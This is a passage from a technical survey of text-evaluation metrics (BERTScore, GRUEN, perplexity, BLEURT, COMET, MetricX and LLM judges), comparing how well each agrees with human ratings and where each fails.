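| Model | BERTScore, true evidence | BERTScore, reversed evidence | Judges, true evidence | Judges, reversed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
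| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek version | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

For five of the seven models, BERTScore is slightly higher for the conclusions from reversed evidence. The standard errors are about 0.01, so these differences are probably noise, but a usable measure of correctness should have fallen sharply.

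Embedding similarity also misses errors other than negation. Ha and colleagues had the models write conclusions from memory, without any abstracts. The judges gave Gemma's conclusions an average of 1.77 when it wrote from memory and 2.58 when it had the true abstracts, but the BERTScores were nearly the same, at 0.845 and 0.840 respectively. BERTScore seems to have mainly reflected topic and style, which were much the same in every condition.

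The judges are also language models, so their scores need checking. On 20 meta-analyses, their scores correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with ratings from people who had medical or biological training. That check covered only conclusions drawn from true evidence or from memory. Checking matters less for the reversed evidence, because a conclusion that follows those abstracts is wrong by design.

The other benchmark uses Greek school and university entrance exams. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) describes a question in which two children have 27 candies between them and one gives some to the other. The task is to find how many each had at the start. The correct answer is 6 and 21, but Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 and 15, which is how many they had afterward. BERTScore gave this answer about 0.70, and an LLM judge gave it 0.

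The reference solution works through both stages, so the wrong numbers also appear in it. A score of 0.70 was not unusual either, since Qwen3-32B, which the judge rated best on these mathematics questions, averaged 0.71 on them.

One example could be a fluke, but Kyriazi and colleagues also report averages for all the open-ended questions. The table gives them as percentages.

| Model | BERTScore, school exams | Judge, school exams | BERTScore, university exams | Judge, university exams |
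|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

On the school exams, BERTScore ranks the four models in the same order as the judge. On the university exams, which have about four times as many open-ended questions, its ranking matches the judge's on only two of the six pairs of models, and it puts the judge's top-ranked model last. The judge was sometimes lenient, and once gave a quarter of the marks to a wrong answer about Ancient Greek, but this leniency is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B.

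### Social bias

Embeddings also pick up social associations from their training text. If "nurse" occurs more often near "she" than near "he", its vector may end up closer to the vector for "she". Two candidates that differ only in the pronoun could then get different scores against a reference that doesn't specify the nurse's sex.

Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BERTScore is Unfair*, studied social bias in metrics built on language models. They compared metrics that match embeddings, such as BERTScore, with metrics that predict a rating or use the probability of generating a text. The type of metric affected fairness more than the choice of language model did, so replacing BERT with another model may not help much. Adding small trained components, called adapters, to the language model's layers reduced the bias, and the metrics still performed well.

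In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) adapted word association tests and found bias in several model-based metrics. Such tests measure, for example, whether male names are closer than female names to words about careers.

Such bias can spread if developers use a metric to train a system as well as to test it. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) reports that biased metrics could not distinguish biased captions from unbiased ones, and that caption generators picked up the metrics' bias when trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring output. The researchers reduced the bias without lowering the metric's correlation with human ratings, so the correlation had not revealed the bias.

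### Adding an entailment model

An entailment model addresses reversed meanings more directly. It estimates whether one text follows from another, and its training data include pairs of contradictory sentences that share most of their words. BERTScore can use embeddings from such a model, which slightly improved its correlations in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but its scoring step still only averages similarities.

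Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, used the entailment model's output directly as the score. They collected 3,000 language model answers to questions from five datasets, and people marked whether each answer matched the reference. The entailment model estimated the probability that the reference followed from the answer. A second version also checked whether the reference appeared word for word in the answer, and combined the two signals with weights fitted by logistic regression.

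The table gives the published accuracies. Readers can calculate the other two columns from the accuracy and F1 figures, which imply that about 73% of the answers were right.

| Method | Accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 67% | 9% |
| Entailment model | 83.6% | 19% | 9% |
| Entailment model and word match | 84.5% | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 18% | 13% |

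At the cutoff used here, BERTScore accepted few wrong answers but only 33% of the right ones. Many of the right answers it rejected were presumably long explanations that looked unlike a short reference. The entailment model accepted about the same share of wrong answers but 81% of the right ones. Adding the word match raised overall accuracy slightly but also increased the number of wrong answers accepted, perhaps because an answer can mention the correct phrase without endorsing it.

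*Revisiting NLI* reports almost identical results for BLEURT and BERTScore on all three measures, so one of the two rows in its table may be a mistake. Its abstract also reports an accuracy of 89.9%, higher than any in the table. The questions mostly have short factual answers, and Balamurali and Cheng say their method misses partly correct and multistep answers. They did not test mathematics, so it is unclear whether an entailment model would have caught the error about the candies.

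### What a similarity score can still do

One can reasonably defend BERTScore on the Greek exam question by saying that it measures similarity and was never meant to check facts, since marking the answer takes some arithmetic. This defence is less convincing for negation, because Zhang and colleagues describe the goal of this kind of evaluation as measuring "semantic equivalence", and a sentence is not equivalent to its negation. Spotting the difference also requires no outside knowledge, because the reference contains the correct claim.

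He et al. argue that failing a test shows only that a metric needs improvement on that kind of error, and that its correlations with human ratings still count in its favor. BLEU passed all their translation tests, yet metrics based on language models agree better with human ratings. Because the tests use artificially damaged text, they can reveal a metric's weakness but don't measure how often real systems make the error.

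BERTScore can therefore still help compare systems that make the errors it misses about equally often. In the invented example above, an exact copy would score 1 and the version with "not" scored 0.968. A system that wrongly added "not" to one sentence in ten would lose only about 0.003 on average, and slightly closer wording elsewhere could make up for that.

In tasks such as translation, where good answers tend to resemble the reference, a low score can also help to identify individual texts that someone should read. A high score suggests that a text is on the right topic and uses similar language to the reference, but when whether it is correct depends on a single number or a "not", an entailment model, an LLM judge or a human reader still has to check the claim.

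## GRUEN and the measurement of language quality without a reference

A reader can tell, without seeing the source article or a better summary, that "Mr Erik Meldik said the." is not a proper sentence. Judging relevance requires knowing something about what the text should contain, but grammatical errors and needless repetition are visible in the text itself. Scoring language quality by similarity to a reference can even give the wrong result, because a clumsy text that reuses the reference's phrases can score higher than a fluent one that makes different points.

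*Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) describes reference-free metrics as suitable when no good reference exists or when the quality being measured doesn't require one. It also cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, in which human ratings made without a reference correlated very weakly with human ratings made against one. A fair test of a reference-free metric therefore needs ratings from people who judged the text without a reference.

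Zhu and Bhat (2020) introduced GRUEN in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*. It scores a candidate text from 0 to 1 and is named after the four qualities it measures, which are grammaticality, non-redundancy, focus, and structure and coherence. These qualities come from the 2006 guidelines for human raters at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), which ran summarization competitions. They cover more than the fluency ratings in SummEval, which Fabbri and colleagues limited to the quality of individual sentences. GRUEN leaves out a fifth quality in the guidelines, referential clarity, meaning whether a reader can tell who or what each pronoun refers to.

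### The four parts

For grammaticality, GRUEN splits the text into sentences and gives each one two scores. The first measures how predictable the words are. BERT can estimate the probability of a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so the program hides each word w in turn and adds up the log probabilities. For sentence i:

lᵢ = Σⱼ log p(wᵢⱼ | all the other words in sentence i)

The second score, gᵢ, comes from a version of BERT that Zhu and Bhat trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). CoLA contains 10,657 English sentences from linguistics publications, each with a label of grammatical or ungrammatical. For a text of n sentences, the grammaticality score is

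y_g = (1/n) × Σᵢ (lᵢ + gᵢ)

The grammaticality formula must omit some scaling, because a sum of log probabilities can't be above zero, yet Zhu and Bhat report grammaticality scores as high as 0.7. The sum also falls with every extra word. Steen and Markert (2022), in *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, say the released code uses the average log probability, which would at least reduce the effect of sentence length.

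In one of Zhu and Bhat's examples, "Orellana shown red card for throwing grass at Sergio Busquets" scores 0.2, and adding "was" and "a" raises the score to 0.7. The first version is normal English for a headline, so the low score makes sense when evaluating full-sentence summaries but not headlines.

For non-redundancy, GRUEN compares every pair of sentences in the text and counts how many of these four statements are true:

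- The longest run of characters that appears in both sentences is over 80% as long as the shorter sentence.
- The longest run of words that appears in both contains over 80% of the shorter sentence's words.
- The edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, is under 60% of the longer sentence's length.
- The two sentences share over 80% of the shorter one's words, in any order.

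(The paper prints these limits with the signs reversed, apparently to show what is allowed, but its examples fit the version above.) Each true statement costs 0.1:

y_r = −0.1 × number of true statements over all pairs

For focus, GRUEN measures the similarity of each sentence to the next one with the word mover's method, an older relative of MoverScore. Each pair of neighbors with a similarity below 0.05 costs 0.1:

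y_f = −0.1 × number of neighboring pairs with similarity below 0.05

Coherence uses sentence-order prediction, a task from the training of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The model sees two consecutive passages and has to tell whether they are in their original order or swapped. GRUEN splits the text at each sentence boundary in turn and gives the model both orders. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, then

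y_c = average of log p over all the splits and both orders

A model that always gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 would produce a score of −0.105, and one that guessed, giving it 0.5, would produce −0.69. Zhu and Bhat give the example of a three-sentence story about a boy who fell down a drain. The story scores 0.0 in its natural order and −0.1 when the rescue comes before the fall.

The final score is the sum of the four parts, y_g + y_r + y_f + y_c.

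### Scoring a short passage

Take the invented passage "The museum opens at nine. The museum opens at nine on Sundays. Tickets cost ten euros." Non-redundancy is the only part that can be worked out entirely by hand. For the first two sentences:

| Check | Value | Limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run of characters | 24 of 25 (96%) | 80% | 0.1 |
| Longest shared run of words | 5 of 5 (100%) | 80% | 0.1 |
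| Edit distance | 11 of 36 (31%) | 60% | 0.1 |
| Shared words | 5 of 5 (100%) | 80% | 0.1 |

The sentence about tickets has no words in common with the other two, and neither pair that includes it incurs a penalty. The non-redundancy score is therefore −0.4. The other parts need a model, so suppose grammaticality is 0.7, the coherence score is 0, and the last two sentences have a similarity of only 0.04, which incurs a penalty of 0.1. The total is then 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2.

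A small change removes most of the penalty without improving the writing. If the passage begins "The museum opens at nine and the museum opens at nine on Sundays", the non-redundancy score rises to 0, because GRUEN doesn't check for repetition within a sentence. Zhu and Bhat acknowledge this limitation, giving the example "In 2012, Spain won the European Championships for a second time in 2012." They also acknowledge that GRUEN misses repetition in different words, as when "Visitors can enter from 9 a.m." follows "The museum opens at nine".

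The check can also reward a meaningless sentence. One of the paper's examples repeats a long description of a murder victim, which incurs a penalty of 0.4. Replacing the second description with "She" removes the penalty, even though in the new sentence the victim "became pallbearers".

Text length also affects the score. GRUEN averages grammaticality over the sentences but adds up the redundancy penalties over all pairs of sentences. Three sentences make 3 pairs and 20 sentences make 190, so a long text can be penalized many more times. A one-sentence text has no pairs or boundaries, so its GRUEN score is just its grammaticality score.

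### Agreement with human ratings

Zhu and Bhat tested GRUEN on seven datasets. The CNN/DailyMail set has 2,086 summaries by four neural systems, rated from 1 to 3 for grammar, non-redundancy and overall language quality. The TAC-2011 set has 4,488 summaries by 51 systems. BAGEL, SFHOTEL and SFREST contain replies from dialogue systems that give information about restaurants and hotels. People rated these replies for naturalness, meaning how likely it was that a native speaker had written them, and for quality, which covers fluency and grammar. The last two datasets contain simplified and compressed texts.

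The table gives Spearman correlations over single texts. SUM-QE is a trained metric from 2019, fitted to ratings of the language in DUC summaries.

| Dataset and rating | Texts | GRUEN | SUM-QE | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, overall | 2,086 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| CNN/DailyMail, grammar | 2,086 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| TAC-2011, readability | 4,488 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL, naturalness | 404 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
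| SFHOTEL, naturalness | 875 | 0.44 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| SFREST, naturalness | 1,181 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Simplification, grammar | 350 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Compression, grammar | 2,955 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

GRUEN's lead over MoverScore is unsurprising, since MoverScore measures closeness to a reference. SUM-QE is a better comparison. GRUEN only matches or slightly outperforms it on summaries, the kind of text SUM-QE was trained on. The lead is larger on dialogue and compression, which were outside that training.

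GRUEN also gave a fair indication of how much work a summary needed. Its correlation with the number of edits that people made to improve each CNN/DailyMail summary was −0.60, compared with −0.32 for MoverScore. (The sign is negative because worse summaries need more edits.)

Noise in the ratings probably makes GRUEN seem less accurate than it is. On the 1,323 CNN/DailyMail summaries that all raters gave the same overall score, its correlation was 0.58 instead of 0.52. MoverScore's correlation hardly changed, from 0.24 to 0.23, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain why it is low.

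Averaging scores over each system's summaries raises GRUEN's correlation with readability from 0.40 to 0.87 across the 51 systems in TAC-2011. At this level, SUM-QE reaches 0.76 and MoverScore 0.42. A developer could reasonably have used GRUEN to compare summarizers of that period, but a correlation of 0.40 is too low for reliable decisions about single summaries.

### Two results for MoverScore on the same data

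MoverScore's correlation of −0.03 with naturalness on SFHOTEL conflicts with the 0.27 that Zhao and colleagues reported in its original evaluation. Both papers use Spearman's correlation over single texts and cite human ratings that Novikova and colleagues published in 2017.

| Correlation with naturalness | SFHOTEL, Zhao and colleagues | SFHOTEL, Zhu and Bhat | BAGEL, Zhao and colleagues | BAGEL, Zhu and Bhat |
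|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.175 | 0.03 | 0.141 | −0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.147 | −0.01 | 0.134 | 0.08 |
| METEOR | 0.148 | −0.04 | 0.127 | 0.02 |
| MoverScore | 0.270 | −0.03 | 0.195 | 0.07 |

A fault in Zhu and Bhat's copy of MoverScore can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations for BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are also lower in their paper. The number of texts is not a good explanation either. For SFHOTEL, Zhao and colleagues describe 398 inputs with roughly two outputs each, or about 800 texts, while Zhu and Bhat have 875. But for BAGEL both papers have 404 texts (202 inputs with two outputs each), and the correlations still differ.

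Two possible causes remain. One is the number of references. Zhao and colleagues had several for each input, whereas Zhu and Bhat don't state how many they used for dialogue. The other is how the correlations were calculated. Zhu and Bhat's appendix mentions an "average correlation score for each dataset", which could mean that they calculated a correlation for each dialogue system and averaged the results. That would give a metric no credit for telling good systems from bad ones. The two papers don't give enough detail to confirm either cause.

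The conflict matters more for BAGEL than for SFHOTEL. On SFHOTEL, GRUEN's 0.44 is well above the higher figure for MoverScore. On BAGEL, its 0.22 is barely above the 0.195 for MoverScore and 0.210 for BERTScore that Zhao and colleagues found. Comparing across papers is risky when the set-ups differ, but GRUEN's advantage on BAGEL may depend a lot on how Zhu and Bhat ran the other metrics.

### Why eight references help

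MoverScore comes close to GRUEN on only one of the seven datasets, text simplification, where it scores 0.62 to GRUEN's 0.65. METEOR does equally well there, with a Spearman correlation of 0.63 and a Pearson correlation of 0.67, above GRUEN's 0.65. GRUEN did not differ significantly from the best of the other metrics on the Williams test.

Each text in this dataset has eight references. If there were only one, a low score could mean that the candidate is ungrammatical or just that it uses different words. A good sentence will probably resemble at least one of eight references, so a low score is better evidence of an error. Zhu and Bhat checked this by varying the number of references. The reference-based metrics agreed better with the grammar ratings as references were added, while GRUEN's agreement stayed the same because it doesn't use references.

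The experiment covers only simplification, which may suit reference-based metrics unusually well because the output tends to stay close to the original sentence. Few researchers can afford eight references per text in any case.

### Which parts matter

Zhu and Bhat also tested GRUEN with some of its parts removed, using the CNN/DailyMail summaries. The grammaticality part accounted for most of the agreement with grammar ratings. Adding focus and non-redundancy improved agreement mainly with the non-redundancy ratings and the number of edits. Adding coherence made no significant difference. They suggest this is because coherence is hard for both models and human raters to judge, but the reason may simply be that nobody had rated these summaries for coherence specifically.

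Steen and Markert later tested GRUEN against SummEval's expert coherence ratings for 17 summarizers. They found that the released code leaves out the coherence part, and the GRUEN team told them that this was intentional. Anyone who uses that code, for example to score replies to hate speech, therefore gets the sum of three parts instead of four.

Even so, the released version had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with coherence over the 17 systems, about as high as any metric in the test. Steen and Markert give several reasons not to read this as a measurement of coherence:

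- GRUEN could not tell 1,000 reference summaries from copies with the sentences in random order. It preferred the original 50.4% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.
- Its correlation fell to 0.18 when they compared summaries by the same system. The least consistent human rater still reached 0.75 on that test.
- Counting capital letters had a correlation of 0.42 over the 17 systems, because only three of them produced capitals and these were among the better ones.

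They then tried the parts separately:

| Part of GRUEN | Kendall correlation with coherence, 17 systems |
|---|---|
| CoLA classifier | 0.57 |
| Non-redundancy | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.49 |
| BERT word probabilities | 0.15 |
| CoLA classifier and non-redundancy | 0.71 |
| Released GRUEN | 0.72 |

The classifier and the redundancy check together do almost as well as the full released version, though neither uses sentence order. The systems that wrote grammatical sentences without repeating themselves also happened to be the more coherent ones. GRUEN also ranked summaries by BART, one of the strongest systems, above those of other systems almost every time, even when people preferred the other summary. Steen and Markert suspect that BART's good grammar is the reason.

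### How unsupervised GRUEN is

GRUEN was developed partly with human judgments, although Zhu and Bhat call it unsupervised and list this as an advantage over SUM-QE. They chose its thresholds and penalties to maximize the correlation with human ratings on a held-out set of texts. If those texts came from CNN/DailyMail, the results for that dataset could be a little too favorable. The CoLA classifier was also trained on human judgments, although these concern sentences in linguistics publications, not machine-written text.

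The objection is fair about terminology, but it probably doesn't undermine the results. A few thresholds and weights can overfit much less than a trained model with millions of parameters. Most of the dialogue replies are also very short. The redundancy and focus thresholds never apply to a one-sentence reply, so tuning them can't have produced the good result on SFHOTEL.

GRUEN's training data limit it to English. Using it for another language would require a different BERT model, an equivalent of CoLA in that language and a new check of the thresholds.

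### Perplexity as a fluency score

Perplexity is an older and simpler reference-free score. A language model reads a text from left to right and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of L tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. GRUEN calculates word probabilities in a similar way, but it also uses the words after each hidden word.

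Perplexity is the standard score for diffusion language models, which start from a corrupted sequence and revise many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why it can be a poor guide to their quality. If G is the distribution of texts from the system under test and R is that of the scoring model, the average negative log probability per text is

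H(G) + KL(G‖R)

A system's expected log-perplexity is the entropy of its output plus a measure of how far that output departs from what the scoring model would write. A system can therefore lower its perplexity by writing text closer to the scoring model's or by writing less varied text. A system that always produces the one text the scoring model considers most likely has the lowest possible perplexity.

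To demonstrate the problem, Franca and Tong wrote a program that lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages and repeats the list until the output reaches 1,024 tokens. The output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", and makes no sense. The table compares this output with real web text and with five of the 12 trained systems in their study. The ratings are Elo scores, which are calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess. Human and LLM ratings are on separate scales and can't be compared with each other.

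| Source | Perplexity | LLM judge (Nemotron) | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 2553 | 1555 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1691 | 1459 |
| Repeated word list | 19.6 | 679 | not rated |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 2026 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 1817 | 1628 |
| Standard left-to-right model | 35.3 | 1681 | 1511 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 1505 | 1406 |

The word list has a lower (better) perplexity than 11 of the 12 trained systems. On another dataset, a list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text. Repeating the list presumably lowers its perplexity, because after the first repetition the scoring model can predict much of what follows.

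Perplexity did much better on the trained systems alone. The Spearman correlation between the perplexity and human rankings of all 12 is 0.66, nearly the same as the 0.67 that Franca and Tong report for the Nemotron judge. Most of the disagreement comes from CoBit-M, which has the lowest perplexity but came ninth with human raters. Without it, the correlation is 0.89. The human rankings are rough because they rest on 300 comparisons of 35-word openings, but they suggest that perplexity is a reasonable measure of fluency unless a system's output is predictable for reasons other than fluency.

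*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four diffusion models, using an LLM judge instead of people. Each model wrote text under 1,140 combinations of settings. Lower perplexity should mean better text, so perplexity should correlate negatively with fluency. For three of the models, its correlation with judged fluency was between −0.77 and −0.88, but for the fourth, LLaDA, it was +0.21. The share of distinct word pairs in LLaDA's output correlated with fluency at 0.93, so its bad texts were probably repetitive, which would also have kept their perplexity low.

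GRUEN has some protection against this. Its redundancy check covers repeated sentences, and the CoLA classifier may reject a sentence that repeats words absurdly. Zhu and Bhat report a score of 0.0 for a summary full of phrases like "the bottle of the bottle". No one has tested whether GRUEN would also reject Franca and Tong's word list.

### Text from current models

All the direct tests of GRUEN above use systems from 2020 or earlier. Current language models rarely make grammatical errors, so GRUEN's grammar component, its most effective part, now has far fewer errors to detect. GRUEN's Pearson correlation with overall quality on CNN/DailyMail was 0.54. By the range restriction formula, it would drop to about 0.31 if the spread of quality halved, and to about 0.16 if the spread fell to a quarter.

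Zhu and Bhat found, however, that most metrics agree with people better on bad texts than on good ones, and that GRUEN is unusually good at recognizing the good ones. This could explain its lead on the dialogue data, where 64% of the replies had high naturalness ratings and only 7% were bad. But recognizing a good reply among replies from systems of that period is easier than ranking two well-written texts.

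Pham and colleagues had to allow for this problem when they collected German summaries and translations from language models for their 2026 study. They chose texts of varying quality so that fluent ones would not dominate. Several of the models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and a model with only 360 million parameters. Their results are encouraging for reference-free scoring in general, since models that used only measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and vocabulary variety, predicted human ratings almost as well as fine-tuned language models. However, a sample chosen to include bad writing can't show how well any metric ranks the usual output of the best models.

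Differences in GRUEN scores between current models may also reflect format more than quality. Chatbots often write headings and bullet points, which a classifier trained on complete sentences could mark as ungrammatical, and longer answers have more pairs of sentences that could be penalized. GRUEN is more likely to be useful for detecting grammatical errors and repeated sentences in the output of small or experimental models, where both are still common.

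## Metrics trained on ratings and language models used as judges

BERTScore uses a hand-designed matching rule, and Zhu and Bhat's GRUEN uses hand-designed penalties. A trained metric instead learns most of its scoring from examples that people have rated, while an LLM judge can score text from written instructions alone. Both usually agree with human ratings better than fixed formulas do, but they can fail on unfamiliar texts and have their own biases.

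### How a trained metric learns from ratings

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, start from BERT. The program feeds it the reference and the candidate together, and BERT returns a vector v that represents the pair. A final layer converts v into a predicted rating ŷ:

ŷ = Wv + b

Training adjusts W, b and BERT's own parameters to bring the predictions close to the human ratings y. The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is the mean squared error:

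loss = (1/N) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

If two translations have ratings of 80 and 60 and the model predicts 70 and 65, the loss is (100 + 25)/2 = 62.5. BERTScore embeds the candidate and the reference separately, but BLEURT's model processes them together, so it can in principle learn that an extra "not" matters.

Human ratings are scarce, and Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 for their first test, so they trained the model on altered sentences before using the ratings. They made about 6.5 million of these from Wikipedia by replacing words, dropping words, or translating a sentence into another language and back. The model learned to predict several automatic scores for each original sentence and its altered version, including BERTScore and the output of an entailment model. The table gives average Kendall correlations with human ratings of single translations into English, over seven language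 pairs each year.

| Metric | WMT 2017 | WMT 2018 | WMT 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sentence version | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT without the practice stage | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

BLEURT leads every year, but its lead over BERTScore shrinks from 0.045 to 0.018. On the competition's official measure for 2019, the two tie at 0.336.

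The practice stage matters more when the test texts are better than the training texts, which happens whenever systems improve. Sellam and colleagues simulated this by training on low-rated translations and testing on high-rated ones. Without the practice stage, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at a moderate skew and below BLEU at a larger one, but with it, BLEURT fell behind only at the most extreme skew.

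COMET also uses the source text. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, turn the source, candidate and reference into one vector each (s, h and r). A small network then predicts the rating from h, r, the products of h with s and with r, and the absolute differences between them. Rei and colleagues trained two versions this way, using the same squared-error loss as BLEURT. A third version learns from pairs in which people preferred translation h⁺ to translation h⁻:

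loss = max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε) + max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

Here d is the distance between two vectors. The loss is zero when the better translation is closer to both the source and the reference than the worse one is, by at least the margin ε.

The next table shows the published Kendall correlations, averaged over eight language pairs from English in 2019. All versions of COMET use the same underlying language model as the BERTScore in the second row.

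| Metric | Human judgments it learned from | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | none | 0.36 |
| BERTScore, same language model | none | 0.50 |
| COMET-HTER | how much editing each translation needed | 0.50 |
| COMET-MQM | errors marked in customer-support chats | 0.52 |
| COMET-RANK | preferences from the 2017 and 2018 competitions | 0.59 |

A metric trained on 173,000 edited translations had almost no advantage over BERTScore. The metric that clearly performed best was trained on the same kind of judgments and text as the test used. It also used a different loss function, so the training data may not explain all of its advantage.

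MetricX is a much larger trained metric from Google. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 13 billion parameters. It is trained first on ordinary quality ratings, mostly by non-experts, and then mainly on professional error marking, scored from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). One version accepts the source, the reference or both, so it also works without a reference.

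A metric trained only on ratings of real translations may not recognize faults that those translations rarely contain. Juraska and colleagues damaged translations in known ways and counted how often the metric preferred the undamaged text. They then added artificial examples of most of these faults to the training data.

| Fault | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24, ratings only | MetricX-24, with artificial examples |
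|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 100% | 54% | 97% |
| Fluent but unrelated text | 88% | 92% | 99% |
| Part of the text missing | 58% | 82% | 96% |
| Whole text repeated | 38% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Final punctuation missing | 66% | 86% | 82% |

A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on ratings could hardly tell a translation from an empty string. MetricX-23 could, because its training data already included empty examples. Adding artificial examples to the training data fixed most of the faults, but someone had to anticipate which examples were needed.

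### Prompting a judge for relevance and for fluency

G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, set a common pattern for LLM judges, in which the judge scores one quality at a time and needs no reference text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) applies G-Eval's format to the SummEval summaries. Each prompt contains an introduction to the task, the definition of one criterion, a list of evaluation steps, the article and summary, and a form with a space for the score. The relevance and fluency prompts quote SummEval's definitions of those qualities, so the judge works from the same wording as the human experts.

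In G-Eval, the language model also writes the evaluation steps itself, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to each:

score = Σₛ s × p(s)

If the model gives one summary a 20% chance of a 3, 50% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, its score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. Another summary with chances of 40%, 50% and 10% scores 3.7. If only the most likely rating counted, the two summaries would tie at 4.

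Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) estimates them by asking for about 100 answers per text and averaging the scores. In the first example above, single answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, so the standard error would be 0.07 for an average of 100 answers and 0.31 for an average of five. A later revision of *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) used five answers in one set-up and set the model's randomness to zero in others.

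Small differences between prompts make scores from different papers hard to compare. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) has the judge model give a score from 1 to 10 and then a reason, so the reason can't influence the score. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* has the model give strengths and weaknesses before scoring.

### Grading answers to statistics questions

Language-model judges have a clear advantage when the quality of an answer depends on its reasoning. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had five language models answer 50 statistics questions. People graded the answers for correctness (40% of the overall grade), explanation (35%) and reasoning (25%). Three of the models then graded the same answers, using the question, a reference solution and the same rubric. The prompt requested all three scores in one reply,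 unlike the prompts in G-Eval.

| Kendall correlation with human grades | Correctness | Explanation | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek as judge | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Mistral as judge | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA as judge | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Ignoring ties, the LLaMA judge orders about 77% of answer pairs the same way people do, compared with 55% for BLEU and 51% for BERTScore. One published example suggests why BLEU and BERTScore do so badly. The reference gives a probability as 0.375 and the answer gives it as 3/8, which is the same number written differently.

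DeepSeek wrote the best answers but was the worst of the three graders, so being good at the task did not make a model a good judge. According to Nagarkar and colleagues, the judges were also lenient with wrong answers. They could be oddly strict too, as when DeepSeek gave a perfect solution 4.5 out of 5 on every criterion despite reporting no fault. These were small open models, so stronger judges may well do better.

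### Thirty-two metrics in ten languages

Rewriting a text in someone else's style is a harder test, because readers can reasonably disagree about style. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, collected about 10,000 such tasks in ten languages, from English and French to Frisian and Swahili. Each had two machine-written versions, and three people rated each version on four dimensions:

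- style accuracy, or how well the new text matches the style sample;
- factual accuracy, or whether it stays true to the original;
- leakage, or whether content from the style sample has slipped in;
- usability, or whether the result is a useful rewrite.

The study compares 32 metrics, including simple string measures, embeddings and LLM judges. The table shows Spearman correlations for a few of them, averaged over the languages. It leaves out the signs, because some metrics measure closeness and others distance.

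| Metric | Style | Factual | Leakage | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.51 | not applicable |
| LaBSE, a multilingual embedding | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.57 | not applicable |
| Gemma 4 31B as judge | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
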